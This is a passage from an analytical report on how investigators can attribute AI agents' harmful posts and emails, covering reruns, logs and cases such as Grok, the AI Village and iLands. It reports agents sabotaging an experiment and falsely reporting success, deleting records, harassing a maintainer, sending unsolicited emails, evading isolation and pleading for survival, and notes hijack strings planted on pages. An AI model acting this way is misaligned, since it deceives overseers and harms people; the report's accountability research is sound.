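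The investigator next searches the session transcripts for the line. When an agent changes a file with its editing tools, the transcript records the new text, so the investigator can find the time of the edit and the model in use. The search has to include shell commands, because an agent can also change files that way.

Even when the agent made the edit, the idea for the line may have come from elsewhere. If the operator had just written "add something about not backing down", the content came from the operator and only the wording came from the model. If the agent had just read a Moltbook post about standing up to humans, the idea may have come from there. If nothing like this came before the edit, the most likely source is the model, working from the instructions it already had.

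If no logged edit contains the line, somebody probably added it in a text editor, although the transcript that recorded the edit could also be missing. The investigator can narrow down the date by finding the last session in which the agent read the file without the line and the first in which the line was there. Both steps are much easier if the operator keeps the agent's folder under version control, which saves every version of a file.

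Before MJ Rathbun's operator came forward, Shambaugh asked on The Shamblog for the history of the agent's SOUL.md, but the operator published only one version. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, the operator then deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable". Unless a backup exists, nobody can search that history now.

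### How to rerun an agent

To set up a rerun test, the researcher copies the agent's files as they were before the post and replaces live websites with saved copies, so that the agent reads the same refusal and its new posts don't reach anyone.

To test the agent's decision to post, the reruns have to begin when it first opens the refusal. Suppose the original agent noted "I should write about this" before it drafted the post. If the reruns begin after that note, most of them will produce a post whatever the persona file contains, because the decision is already in the context. Those reruns can only show why the agent took the position it did or worded it so harshly.

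The researcher then fixes the exact version of the model and settings such as temperature and how much reasoning the model does before it answers. The operator may not know all the settings that matter. Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) found in *Toward Agentic Governance* that four deployment choices operators usually can't see each changed how often an agent responded in public forums.

The next step is to run the restored agent many times without changing it, because runs can differ greatly even under identical conditions. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a startup founder asks an agent to send investors a misleading notice. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notice and later removed the record of a suspicious payment to the founder, while in another it recognised the problem and refused. If the restored agent never produces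 anything like the original post, either the restoration is incomplete or the post was a rare event.

Once the behaviour reappears, the researcher can change one instruction at a time. Deleting "Don't stand down" shows what effect that line had. Replacing it with the opposite instruction, "Accept a maintainer's decision", shows whether an instruction could have prevented the post, even if the original line didn't cause it. But if "Don't stand down" and "Call things out" are each enough to produce an attack, deleting only one will change nothing, and the researcher would have to delete both to see an effect.

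The researcher then runs a second model with the original persona file and with the changed one, which makes four combinations. Finally, someone who doesn't know which combination produced which text scores the results. They use a definition of "hostile" that the researcher wrote beforehand, such as "accuses a named person of bad motives". Ideally, the scorer rates the decision to post, the position and the tone separately.

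Repeated runs can show that models behave differently in the same scenario, as they did in Lynch and colleagues' largest comparison. In the scenario, an agent in a simulated AI laboratory had objected to an experiment, but its managers had decided to go ahead. The researchers ran it 20 times on each of twelve models and had GPT-5.5 classify the transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. Of the other eleven models, ten never interfered secretly and one did so once.

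Gemini showed the behaviour in 11 of 20 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 34% to 74% for its true rate. For a model with no cases in 20 runs, the same method gives 0% to 16%. Lynch and colleagues conclude that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank the models. Their intervals also don't account for errors by GPT-5.5, which judged the runs. They developed the scenario mainly by testing versions on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so it may elicit the behaviour more readily from those models. Reruns of real incidents have a similar bias, because people investigate an incident when one model did something remarkable in it. Other models will therefore tend to look better in that situation than they would across many situations.

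### An example with 200 runs

Suppose an agent has published a hostile post, and a researcher reruns the agent 50 times in each of the four combinations. The table shows invented counts of how many runs end in a hostile post.

| | Original persona file | Neutral persona file | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 of 50 (60%) | 4 of 50 (8%) | 52 points |
| Another model | 12 of 50 (24%) | 2 of 50 (4%) | 20 points |
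| Difference | 36 points | 4 points | 32 points |

For the original model, replacing the persona file with a neutral one removes 52 percentage points. With n runs in each cell and rates p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

The 95% margin of error here is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/50 + 0.08 × 0.92/50), or about 16 points, so the true effect is probably between 36 and 68 points. For the other model, the effect is 20 points, with an interval of about 7 to 33 points.

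The persona file therefore had a larger effect on the original model, by 52 − 20 = 32 points. This difference, called an interaction, has a margin of error of about 20 points, which is wider than the other two margins because it combines the uncertainty of all four cells.

The interaction means that the original persona file brings out a difference between the models that is hard to see with the neutral file. With the neutral file, the models write hostile posts in 8% and 4% of runs, a gap that chance could easily produce. With the original file, the gap is 36 percentage points. If the operator blamed the model, we could reply that it rarely writes hostile posts with a neutral file. If the model's developer blamed the persona file, we could reply that another model wrote less than half as many hostile posts with the same file.

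The size of the interaction depends on whether we compare ratios or differences in percentage points. The original file multiplies the rate of hostile posts by 7.5 for the original model and by 6 for the other. These ratios are close, but they are very uncertain because the neutral cells contain only four and two hostile posts. Using ratios, a researcher could say that the file affects both models about equally and that the original model starts from a higher rate. The data fit both this description and one based on percentage points. The difference in percentage points matters more to the people agents attack, because it determines how many hostile posts the file adds.

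If the restoration is accurate, the original post very probably wouldn't have appeared with the neutral file. Even if every run that would be hostile with the neutral file would also be hostile with the original one, only 4 of the 30 hostile runs would have happened anyway. So at least 26 of them, or 87%, needed the original file. By the same reasoning, at least 18, or 60%, needed the original model rather than the other one. The two percentages add up to more than 100% because many of the posts needed both.

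### What defeats a rerun

A rerun requires access to the original model. Outsiders lose access when a company withdraws a closed model, though anyone can keep a copy of an open one. In the matplotlib case, we don't know which model the agent used. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists an "Unknown large language model" among the systems in its entry.

Websites change too, especially after an incident becomes famous. A web search for Shambaugh now brings up accounts of the attack, which the original agent couldn't have read. According to a commenter on The Shamblog, people filled the agent's GitHub pages with a string that makes Claude refuse to continue, and with attempts to hijack any agent that reads them. A Claude agent sent to the live pages might refuse because of that string, which wasn't there on the day of the attack. Using saved copies of the pages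 solves this problem, but newer models may have learned about the incident in training.

An agent may also recognise that it is being tested. In Lynch and colleagues' laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is no clear difference. However, a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed in so few runs, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

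Missing memory is harder to deal with. An agent that had spent a week on Moltbook may have had other agents' complaints in its notes, and OpenClaw replaces the older part of a long session with a summary. If the researcher doesn't have the notes, a low rate of hostile posts in repeated runs might mean only that the missing material contributed to the original post.

Some posts are also too rare to reproduce in a small number of runs. Suppose an agent attacks a maintainer after one refusal in a thousand. The chance of seeing at least one attack in 50 runs is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, and a researcher would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. But if 10,000 such agents each receive one refusal, about ten will attack, and one of those posts may become news. Therefore, 50 reruns without an attack would be weak evidence that an operator ordered the post.

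Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the matplotlib incident. Lynch and colleagues cite the incident as a real-world warning sign, but their four case studies cover other kinds of misconduct. A faithful rerun is no longer possible because the machine is gone and the model is unknown.

A researcher could still run a rougher test by giving several models the published SOUL.md, a saved copy of the closed request and a blog. If most of them attacked the maintainer, the operator's account could explain the post without a hidden order. If none did, the result would be hard to interpret, because the original agent's model and memory might have made the difference. Both public copies of SOUL.md also date from after the attack, so they may differ from the version the agent had at the time.

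### Asking the agent and reading its reasoning

An agent's own explanation of why it published a post is usually weak evidence. A later session doesn't remember writing the post unless the old conversation is in its context. Without it, the agent produces a plausible explanation from the post and whatever notes exist, much as an outsider would. If the operator has since changed models, as MJ Rathbun's operator often did, the explanation may come from a different model.

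MJ Rathbun's comment about its operator's guidance has this problem. The agent also made the comment while disputing the claim that "the operator is responsible", and compared its operator to a boss who warns an employee only after the damage is done. An explanation that an agent gives while arguing over blame may be shaped more by the argument than by what happened.

Specific questions about checkable facts, such as "Did you receive a message about Shambaugh before you wrote the post?", work better than "Why did you write it?" In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file so that an experiment would do nothing, then reported that the job had completed successfully. When the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved file, the agent admitted that it hadn't and described the replacement. The researchers could check this admission against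 the record of the agent's actions.

Reruns can test an agent's explanations, because the researcher knows what each copy read. In the 200-run example, the original model produced four hostile posts with a neutral persona file. If the copies that wrote them cited an instruction to be combative, which they never received, we would have good reason to distrust the same explanation from the original agent.

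The reasoning a model writes before it acts is better evidence than a later explanation, because it can influence the action. Before Gemini replaced the file, it reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team and wrote, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." This makes it very unlikely that the replacement was an accident. In the matplotlib case, a line such as "my operator wants me to answer this" or "my SOUL.md says not to stand down" would have been a valuable lead.

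The absence of such a line would prove much less. Gruber and Hilgert note that, in tests by model providers and independent researchers, models often failed to mention the cues that influenced their answers. OpenClaw can store only the reasoning the provider sends, and several major providers send summaries or encrypted text instead of the full version. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but a summary may leave out the remark an investigator needs. Lynch and colleagues treat written reasoning with caution and read it alongside nearby runs and ablations. If an agent's reasoning cites a line in its persona file, a researcher can delete that line and see whether the behaviour becomes rarer.

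### Working backwards to a hidden prompt

When nobody will release an agent's instructions, an investigator can try to infer them from what the agent wrote. In the notation used earlier, with c for the instructions and y for the post:

p(c | y, x; w) ∝ p(y | x, c; w) · p(c)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A set of instructions is more probable the more often it would lead to such a post and the more common it was to begin with. The table uses invented numbers to apply this to one hostile post and three possible sets of instructions. The models differ only in how often they write hostile posts with the default files.

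| Hidden instructions | Probability before the post | Chance of a hostile post, model A | Probability after, model A | Chance of a hostile post, model B | Probability after, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to attack | 5% | 90% | 34% | 90% | 17% |
| A combative persona, no order | 25% | 30% | 56% | 30% | 29% |
| Default files only | 70% | 2% | 10% | 20% | 54% |

An order produces a hostile post most reliably, but it isn't the most likely explanation for either model. A combative persona is more likely for model A because operators use one more often than they give an order. The default files are more likely for model B because it is fairly hostile without any encouragement. An investigator who doesn't know which model wrote a post therefore can't say much about the prompt behind it.

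Standing instructions are easier to detect with more posts, because a persona file affects everything an agent writes. Thirty blunt posts full of swearing would be good evidence that the file has a line encouraging both. We could infer what the line means from the posts, but not its exact words or who added it. People most want to know about a single order to attack somebody, which is much harder to detect because it may affect only one post.

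### The record an operator would have to keep

For an outsider to check where a post came from, the operator would have to keep at least the following:

- every message, timer or other agent that started a run, with the sender and time
- the full text that the model read at each step, including memory and web pages
- the exact model version, the provider, the agent software's version and all settings
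- everything the model returned, including reasoning, along with each tool call and its result
- every version of the persona, rules and memory files, with a record of who or what changed them

Much of this matches existing proposals. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends logs of the inputs and outputs of each part of an agent, with timestamps and an identifier for the model. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds the text of the model's reasoning and recommends keeping a full copy of any memory the agent can rewrite. It also warns that logs kept for only six months may expire before anyone notices that someone has been gradually corrupting an agent.

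Storage is a minor obstacle. OpenClaw's estimate of 100,000 tokens for a full history is roughly 400,000 characters. With 48 heartbeats a day and ten model calls in each, saving the full history at every call would take about 190 megabytes a day, or 35 gigabytes in six months. Most of that text repeats from one call to the next, so compression would make it far smaller.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a personal agent's context can include its owner's emails, health and finances. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests that operators release redacted logs at first and give investigators fuller ones if a case needs them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after an organisation has replaced names or combined records. For a post like the attack on Shambaugh, the operator could release only the logs from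 the hours around publication, but then an investigator couldn't tell whether an earlier chat had shaped the post.

A complete record is also of little use if the operator can rewrite it after an incident. One remedy is to send an outside party a hash of each day's logs on the same day. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the logs, so the operator could keep them private and still prove later that they hadn't changed. It can't show that the logs were complete when the operator made the hash, so an investigator would want to compare them with the model provider's records. That would have been difficult with MJ Rathbun, whose operator used several providers.

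## What do cases with better-known causes show?

Nobody can rerun the matplotlib agent, and its operator is still anonymous. In three other cases, a named organisation ran the system and published part of the system's instructions or log. The cases involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI; the AI Village, a non-profit's public experiment with agents; and iLands, a commercial platform for agents.

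### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok answers users on the social network X, and nobody approves its replies before they appear. In May 2025 it made false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans in reply to questions on various topics, and by the next day it had apparently stopped. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, xAI blamed an employee who had bypassed its code review, but did not disclose the person's name or the change. Grok told users that its system prompt directed it to accept "white genocide" in South Africa as real. Grok's statement is better evidence than an agent's account of an old decision, because a chatbot has its system prompt in its context, but models also invent system prompt text.

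The pattern of the posts supports xAI's account. A tendency in the model's weights should appear before and after the incident, and mostly on related subjects. Here a single subject turned up in unrelated conversations for about a day, as we would expect from an inserted instruction. xAI's explanation doesn't rule out a temporary swap to a different model, which could have had the same effect.

The July case is less clear. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, as ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* describes. xAI traced the posts to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update brought back a set of outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. In a statement that Willison (2025)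 reproduces, xAI reported that it had run ablations to find the lines responsible, and it named three:

- a line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- an instruction to pick up a post's tone, context and language and to match them in the reply
- a line that began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging"

None of these lines mentions Hitler or Jews, so they describe a character without assigning it a position. Part of the position came from users. xAI found that the instructions made Grok reinforce whatever leanings were already in a thread, including hate speech, and Musk complained that it had been "too compliant to user prompts". The rest presumably came from training, where the model learned what people who boast of offending the politically correct tend to post.

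xAI also claimed that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", a phrase that Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts* quotes. The ablations don't support that. If the posts stop when somebody deletes three lines, this model needed those lines to produce them. To show that the model made no difference, xAI would have had to give other models the same lines and the same threads and get similar posts. Its statement includes no comparison of this kind and no counts of runs. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concluded that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed.

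Other instructions were also suspicious. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had updated Grok's public prompt with a line about not shying away from "politically incorrect" claims. *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* reports that the outdated set included "maximally based", internet slang for being defiantly unconcerned with others' approval. eWeek quotes another line about being "extremely skeptical" of mainstream authority and media. These lines may have had no effect, or tests that removed one line at a time may have missed their effect.

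After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts. That was of limited help in July, because the three old lines that xAI later blamed entered through a separate piece of code and were not in the published prompt.

### The AI Village's thank-you emails

The AI Village is run by Sage, a non-profit that gives agents built on several companies' models a computer, a group chat and a shared goal. The first goal, in April 2025, was to raise money for charity. The emails that made the project notorious came from a later goal. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the full message that ten agents received on 22 December. The message gave them until the end of the week to do "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness as you can" for a variety of people, and required confirmation that the recipient appreciated each one. It didn't mention emails, thank-you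 notes or programmers.

On Christmas Day, the agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, one of the creators of the Go programming language, to thank him for four decades of work. Pike responded furiously in public. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the events from logs that the project's website sends to every visitor's browser. The agent found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change, which reveals the author's email. It then wrote the message over several short sessions and sent it about six minutes after reporting that it had the address. Afterwards it listed Linus Torvalds and Ken Thompson among possible next recipients.

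The log therefore settles the question that remained open in the matplotlib case. The organisers set the goal of kindness, and the agent decided to send thank-you emails and chose Pike as a recipient. Willison searched the log for Pike's name, so he could have missed a human message that didn't mention Pike. But the goal message is public, and AI Digest describes the agents as working "almost entirely autonomously" after it.

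The goal did affect the choice of means, because "as many as you can" favours acts that an agent can easily repeat, and every agent had a Google account. The organisers also included a restraint, asking the agents to confirm that people were pleased, but the agents mostly ignored it and confirmed instead that each message was in the Sent folder. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts and received one confirmed warm reply, according to a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that AI Digest warns may contain errors. The agents' instructions don't explain why they checked the Sent folder instead of people's reactions, so this substitution is the best evidence in this case that the models contributed something themselves.

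The behaviour may also be a habit that goes beyond this goal. In an earlier two-week period, four Claude agents in the village had sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists, most of which contained factual errors or made-up claims. GPT-5.2 also sent thank-you notes in December, so the behaviour was not limited to Anthropic's models. But the agents could read one another's messages and may have copied the idea.

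Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, responded by adding an instruction not to send unsolicited emails, and said the agents had followed it so far. He acknowledged that the team should probably have done this earlier, when agents began emailing organisations while working on a goal to reduce poverty. Nobody had requested the email to Pike, but by December the organisers had good reason to expect emails like it.

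### The iLands emails

The iLands emails are closer to advocacy, because in many of them the agents pleaded for themselves. PawLogic launched the iLands platform in July 2026. According to Inc. Russia, which summarises a report in *Nature*, a user gives an agent a name, a purpose and a personality, and the agent runs on a model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. The agent pays for its activity in "tokens", which are a currency on iLands, not pieces of text.

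On 12 August, the philosopher Toby Ord asked on X whether others were getting emails from AI agents claiming they might die soon without help. KALW's *An AI agent pitched our newsroom a story* (2026) reports a surge of such messages in the week of 7 September. Jeff Sebo, a New York University philosopher who studies AI consciousness, said he received about 40 in a week (Koebler, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, 2026). Nearly all began by discussing his research, and most asked for a donation or offered to work for pay. An agent called Yun wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first 20 dollars, according to Infobae's *Agentes de inteligencia artificial vinculados a iLands mandan correos e intentan cobrar* (2026).

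PawLogic has publicly explained the rule behind these pleas. In a post that Smith (2026) shared as a screenshot, founder Kaixin Tang called tokens "basically metabolism". About 1,000 tokens represent a dollar of computing. A new agent started with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and used about 230 a day on average, so its starting balance would last 13 to 43 days. At zero, the agent enters "Deep Rest", which Tang described as recoverable. PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026) adds that a dormant agent keeps its history and assets.

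An agent that warned of running out could therefore be right, but "die" overstated what would happen. At the time of Tang's post, 173 of more than 27,000 agents, or about 0.6%, were in Deep Rest. The dramatic wording could have come from a model's training, since stories about machines facing shutdown are common. It could also have come from the platform's vocabulary, since PawLogic's launch announcement describes agents lighting virtual candles for a "fallen" one. Knowing what the company tells agents in their instructions about an empty balance would help distinguish these explanations, but its public announcements are addressed to people.

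KALW's reporter gave a different explanation on air. As far as she could find, the agents' alarm came from "some bad code, more or less", they were mistaken about running out, and the problem was over. She didn't name a source, so the fault is best treated as an unconfirmed report. A fault might explain a sudden surge in September, but Ord's question came almost four weeks earlier, and Tang presented scarcity as part of the design. Scarcity also continued afterwards. Lider's *Kako ubiti AI agenta u manje od dva tjedna* (2026) describes creating an agent on 1 October that received 5,000 tokens and had to live within them.

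Tang apologised to Sebo and wrote that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". This is the company's finding about itself, and it does not rule out that a person gave the agent its aim. An owner who wrote "find paid work" as an agent's purpose would have assigned the aim without orchestrating the emails. The platform may also have encouraged outside earnings without directing agents to email anyone. On its website, iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* credits an agent with the first completed case of external income in a "First Paycheck program". The programme's name suggests encouragement, though it could have begun after the emails did.

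Forty similar emails to one person don't require a coordinator either. If each came from a different agent, they came from about 0.15% of the 27,000 agents, and an agent searching for someone sympathetic to AI systems would be likely to find Sebo. For the same reason, the emails are very weak evidence of what a typical iLands agent does. Some agents wrote without pleading. Jay, in *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, reproduces an iLands agent's ordinary sales pitch, which offered competitor research for a flat 20 dollars.

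Ernie Smith, who received over a dozen pitches, wrote in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) that the agents were "hustling to keep their own lights on". The emails fit that description, but they don't show that a model values its own continuation. An agent with a low balance in its context and an aim to earn is likely to try selling something, and a plea for survival is an obvious sales argument. PawLogic is best placed to investigate this because it has records of many agents on different models under the same token rule. It reports that model families showed recurring tendencies, such as chasing small jobs or forming mutual-aid networks, but its launch announcement gives no figures. It could start by counting pleading emails per thousand agents, broken down by model and by the purpose the owner wrote. But because owners and agents choose the models, PawLogic would have to assign models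 randomly to show that the model caused a difference.

### Who decided what

A model wrote the words in the Grok and AI Village cases, and almost certainly in most of the iLands emails. The other two decisions had different sources in each case.

| Case | Decision to send | Position or aim | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | xAI's software, when a user addressed Grok | Probably a line an employee added | Position assigned, if Grok quoted its prompt correctly |
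| Grok, July 2025 | The same | The thread, the restored lines and the model's training | Character described |
| AI Village | The agent | Kindness from the organisers, thanking Pike from the agent | An aim, with no means specified |
| iLands | Probably the agent, though an owner could have prompted it | The need for tokens from the platform, perhaps an aim from the owner | Unknown, and probably different for each agent |

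The AI Village doesn't fit neatly into the four levels of instruction, because its organisers assigned a goal that an agent could pursue without taking any position. A goal like "earn money" or "get our code accepted" can also lead to advocacy, if the agent decides that persuading people is the easiest way to achieve it.

Like Moltbook's suggested topics, the token rule gave many agents a common subject without dictating what they would write. But it probably influenced them more strongly, because an agent can ignore a suggested topic without consequence.

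### The dispute over "rogue" agents

By September 2026, journalists were using "rogue" for many kinds of unexpected agent behavior, from breaking into websites to posting on abandoned ones. In *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, Higgins (2026) objects that the word implies an agent decided on its own to do something prohibited. In his view, OpenAI's agents hacked into outside databases because the company hadn't forbidden it, and calling them rogue lets the company avoid responsibility. He also objects to OpenAI's statement that its agents sent data to outside services "when they shouldn't have", because it blames the agents.

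Glyn Moody similarly objects in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) that "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. Yet he also describes agents "evading containment" and taking unauthorised actions. One of his examples counts against Higgins's argument, because OpenAI had intended about 1,200 agents to be isolated from each other and they found a way to communicate. Higgins's evidence that there were no restrictions is thin, since it is mainly a post in which OpenAI's chief executive announced a review of agents' internet access.

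Other groups consider unrequested conduct worth recording. The UK's AI Security Institute titled its report on one incident "unsanctioned agent behaviour", which describes the agent's lack of permission without implying that it was rebellious. Volunteers on a server called Swarmchasers search the web for traces of agents, and by September they had linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that much of this lacks independent confirmation and that the volunteers can read the posts but usually can't tell who ran the agents. Most of their finds would go unrecorded if they could report only conduct with a known operator.

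Much of the disagreement comes from using one word to claim both that nobody requested the conduct and that nobody is responsible for it. The AI Village shows that the first claim can be true when the second is false. Binksmith's team never ordered the emails, but he accepted that it should have acted sooner. Higgins is right to reject the second claim, but he can do so without denying the first.

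A useful report would also distinguish conduct that the instructions didn't mention from conduct they prohibited. The AI Village's instructions didn't mention unsolicited emails until 26 December, when they prohibited them, so identical emails could fall into different categories depending on when they were sent. Repeated violations of a clear prohibition would be much stronger evidence about the model than one email sent under a vague goal.

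### What operators gain from each explanation

A company that sells a model has a reason to blame instructions, which it can quickly delete. xAI gave that kind of explanation three times in 2025. In February, after Grok disregarded sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, xAI blamed a prompt change by a former OpenAI employee. It gave the other two explanations in May and July. All three could be true, since a prompt is easy to change and xAI's controls were evidently weak. But blaming the prompt also protects the model, which is xAI's main product, and xAI was responsible for both the prompt and the model's training.

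PawLogic benefits from its agents' autonomy because that is what it sells. Its launch announcement describes agents as "making every decision independently". In September, Tang explained emails that people resented by saying there had been no directive to send them. By late October, the iLands website featured success stories about two agents that had emailed philosophers. One had written to Ord and become the platform's "earliest verified USD earner", and the other had written to Henry Shevlin and won a paid commission. PawLogic can thus present an unrequested email as proof that its product works, or say that nobody decided to send it if it is badly received.

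Autonomy also has value for an experiment. Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agents Unsolicited Act of Kindness* reports that Binksmith defended the AI Village as a way to observe agents' "proclivities", which detailed instructions would have obscured. His admission about the late prompt change is more trustworthy than most operators' statements because it was against his interest and anyone can check it against public logs.

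A signature can also lead people to blame the wrong party. The email to Pike was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw comments from people outraged at Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment.

### Responsibility under laws and platform rules

Shambaugh argued that a message does the recipient the same harm whether or not somebody ordered it. Rules for unwanted email can apply either way. Smith wrote that iLands' approach doesn't respect CAN-SPAM, the US law on commercial email, which requires a way to opt out, among other things. iLands has since added an unsubscribe link, and Koebler confirmed that it appears in the emails. If Smith is right, somebody still has to count as the sender. On iLands, that could be the user who gave the agent its purpose or the company that gave it an email address.

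In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes an iLands agent that offered him a memo on his publishing tool. The agent disclosed that it was AI, but he couldn't tell whether a person had decided to contact him or who would take responsibility if he answered. iLands' documentation allows agents to contact people, subject to the capabilities and permissions that are switched on. According to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026), co-founder Lijin Chen said the company can't guarantee that it will stop malicious conduct, especially when users try to provoke it. This suggests that the user is responsible for the agent's purpose and the company for its limits, though each could still blame the other.

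The US standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies of agents on an isolated server, lists the initiative's priorities as agent identity, authorisation and security. The initiative is standards work and doesn't make anyone liable for what an agent publishes. A reliable identity would let a recipient find the operator, and a record of authorisation would show what the operator had permitted. Establishing whether the operator asked for a particular post would still require the fuller record of messages, instructions and tool calls.
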